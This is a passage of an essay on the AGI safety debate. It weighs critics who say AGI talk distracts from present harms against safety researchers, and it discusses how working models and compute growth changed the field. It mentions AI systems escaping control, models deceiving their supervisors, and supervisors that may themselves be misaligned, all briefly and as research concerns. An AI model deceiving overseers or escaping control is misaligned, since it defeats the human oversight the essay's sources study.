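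Hattiangadi and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that progress depends on many kinds of improvement, any of which could become a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues agree and discuss several bottlenecks, so the disagreement is about how likely these are to hold back progress. Chan and colleagues also say that some tentative extrapolations point to AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. Hattiangadi and colleagues misreport this as a prediction that AI will fully automate its own research by 2028.

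People worried about the climate and people worried about AGI can sometimes support the same policy. Slowing the construction of ever larger AI systems, for example, would reduce both their energy use and the risk of losing control of them.

### The charge that AGI talk crowds out present harms

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for data centres and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems harm people. In the institute's view, warnings of catastrophe have the same effect as promises of utopia, because both make faulty products look immensely powerful. They also encourage the United States to treat AI as an arms race with China.

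Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, writes that people who doubt AGI apologise for it at conferences to stay in the conversation, and that bringing up corporate power there seems "political" while talk of safety does not. Salvaggio thinks the biggest danger is misplaced faith in AI. If officials hear for years that AI is about to surpass everyone, they may trust brittle systems with decisions about people's lives.

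Part of this charge is right, and Shah and colleagues supply evidence for it. They recognise a large group of "structural" risks, which come from incentives, institutions and the interaction of many people and machines, but leave them out of the plan. They say governance is at least as important as their technical work, but a company spends its research budget on work it can do. Salvaggio's warning about trust applies to safety research too. A plan that uses AI to supervise AI depends on reliable supervisors, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisors might themselves be misaligned.

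It is harder to show that attention to AGI takes anything away from work on present harms. Neither the institute nor Salvaggio measures such a loss, and the history since 2009 gives some reason to doubt that it is large. The AAAI panel's shorter-term problems persisted while hardly anyone in the profession was working on AGI. Companies had commercial reasons to collect data, and governments had political reasons not to stop them, regardless of stories about superintelligence.

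Much of the safety work aimed at AGI also addresses harm from ordinary AI systems. An auditor who can inspect an AI company for signs of runaway research can also examine how it tests its products, and a rule that makes companies report incidents would cover biased systems as well as escaped ones. Chan and colleagues' proposals include checks on how governments use AI and access to AI for citizens who want to contest unlawful decisions. But if lawmakers write the rules only for the most advanced systems, the rules won't help people harmed by cheap, less capable ones.

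### Belief or working systems?

The change in safety research depended on having actual models to work with, as well as on believing in AGI. Yudkowsky and his colleagues already believed in AGI in 2000, long before the change, but they had only imaginary agents to study, so they could not use layered monitoring or test what a model had learned.

Across the profession as a whole, AI systems improved before researchers changed their views. Burden cites figures showing that the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, and then about every six months until around 2015. Selman attributed his colleagues' change in mood mainly to machines gaining the ability to see. Horvitz's case fits this order of events, because the biggest change between his scepticism in 2009 and his signature in 2026 was in what AI could do. But he and McIlraith are only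 two of the panel's 25 members, and their signatures are not evidence of what the others think.

Even with working systems to study, researchers choose their questions partly by what they expect to happen next. Hattiangadi and colleagues examined the same break-in at Hugging Face as Chan and colleagues did, and concluded that the public should worry about energy. Someone who regards a language model as an unreliable tool will study its errors and whom they harm, while someone who regards it as an early form of AGI will study whether its successors can deceive a supervisor. Good experiments are now possible on both questions.

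The belief that AGI could be built also helped produce the systems. Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind to build AGI, and its success with games did a lot to persuade others that the aim was realistic. Legg co-wrote the company's 2025 safety plan.
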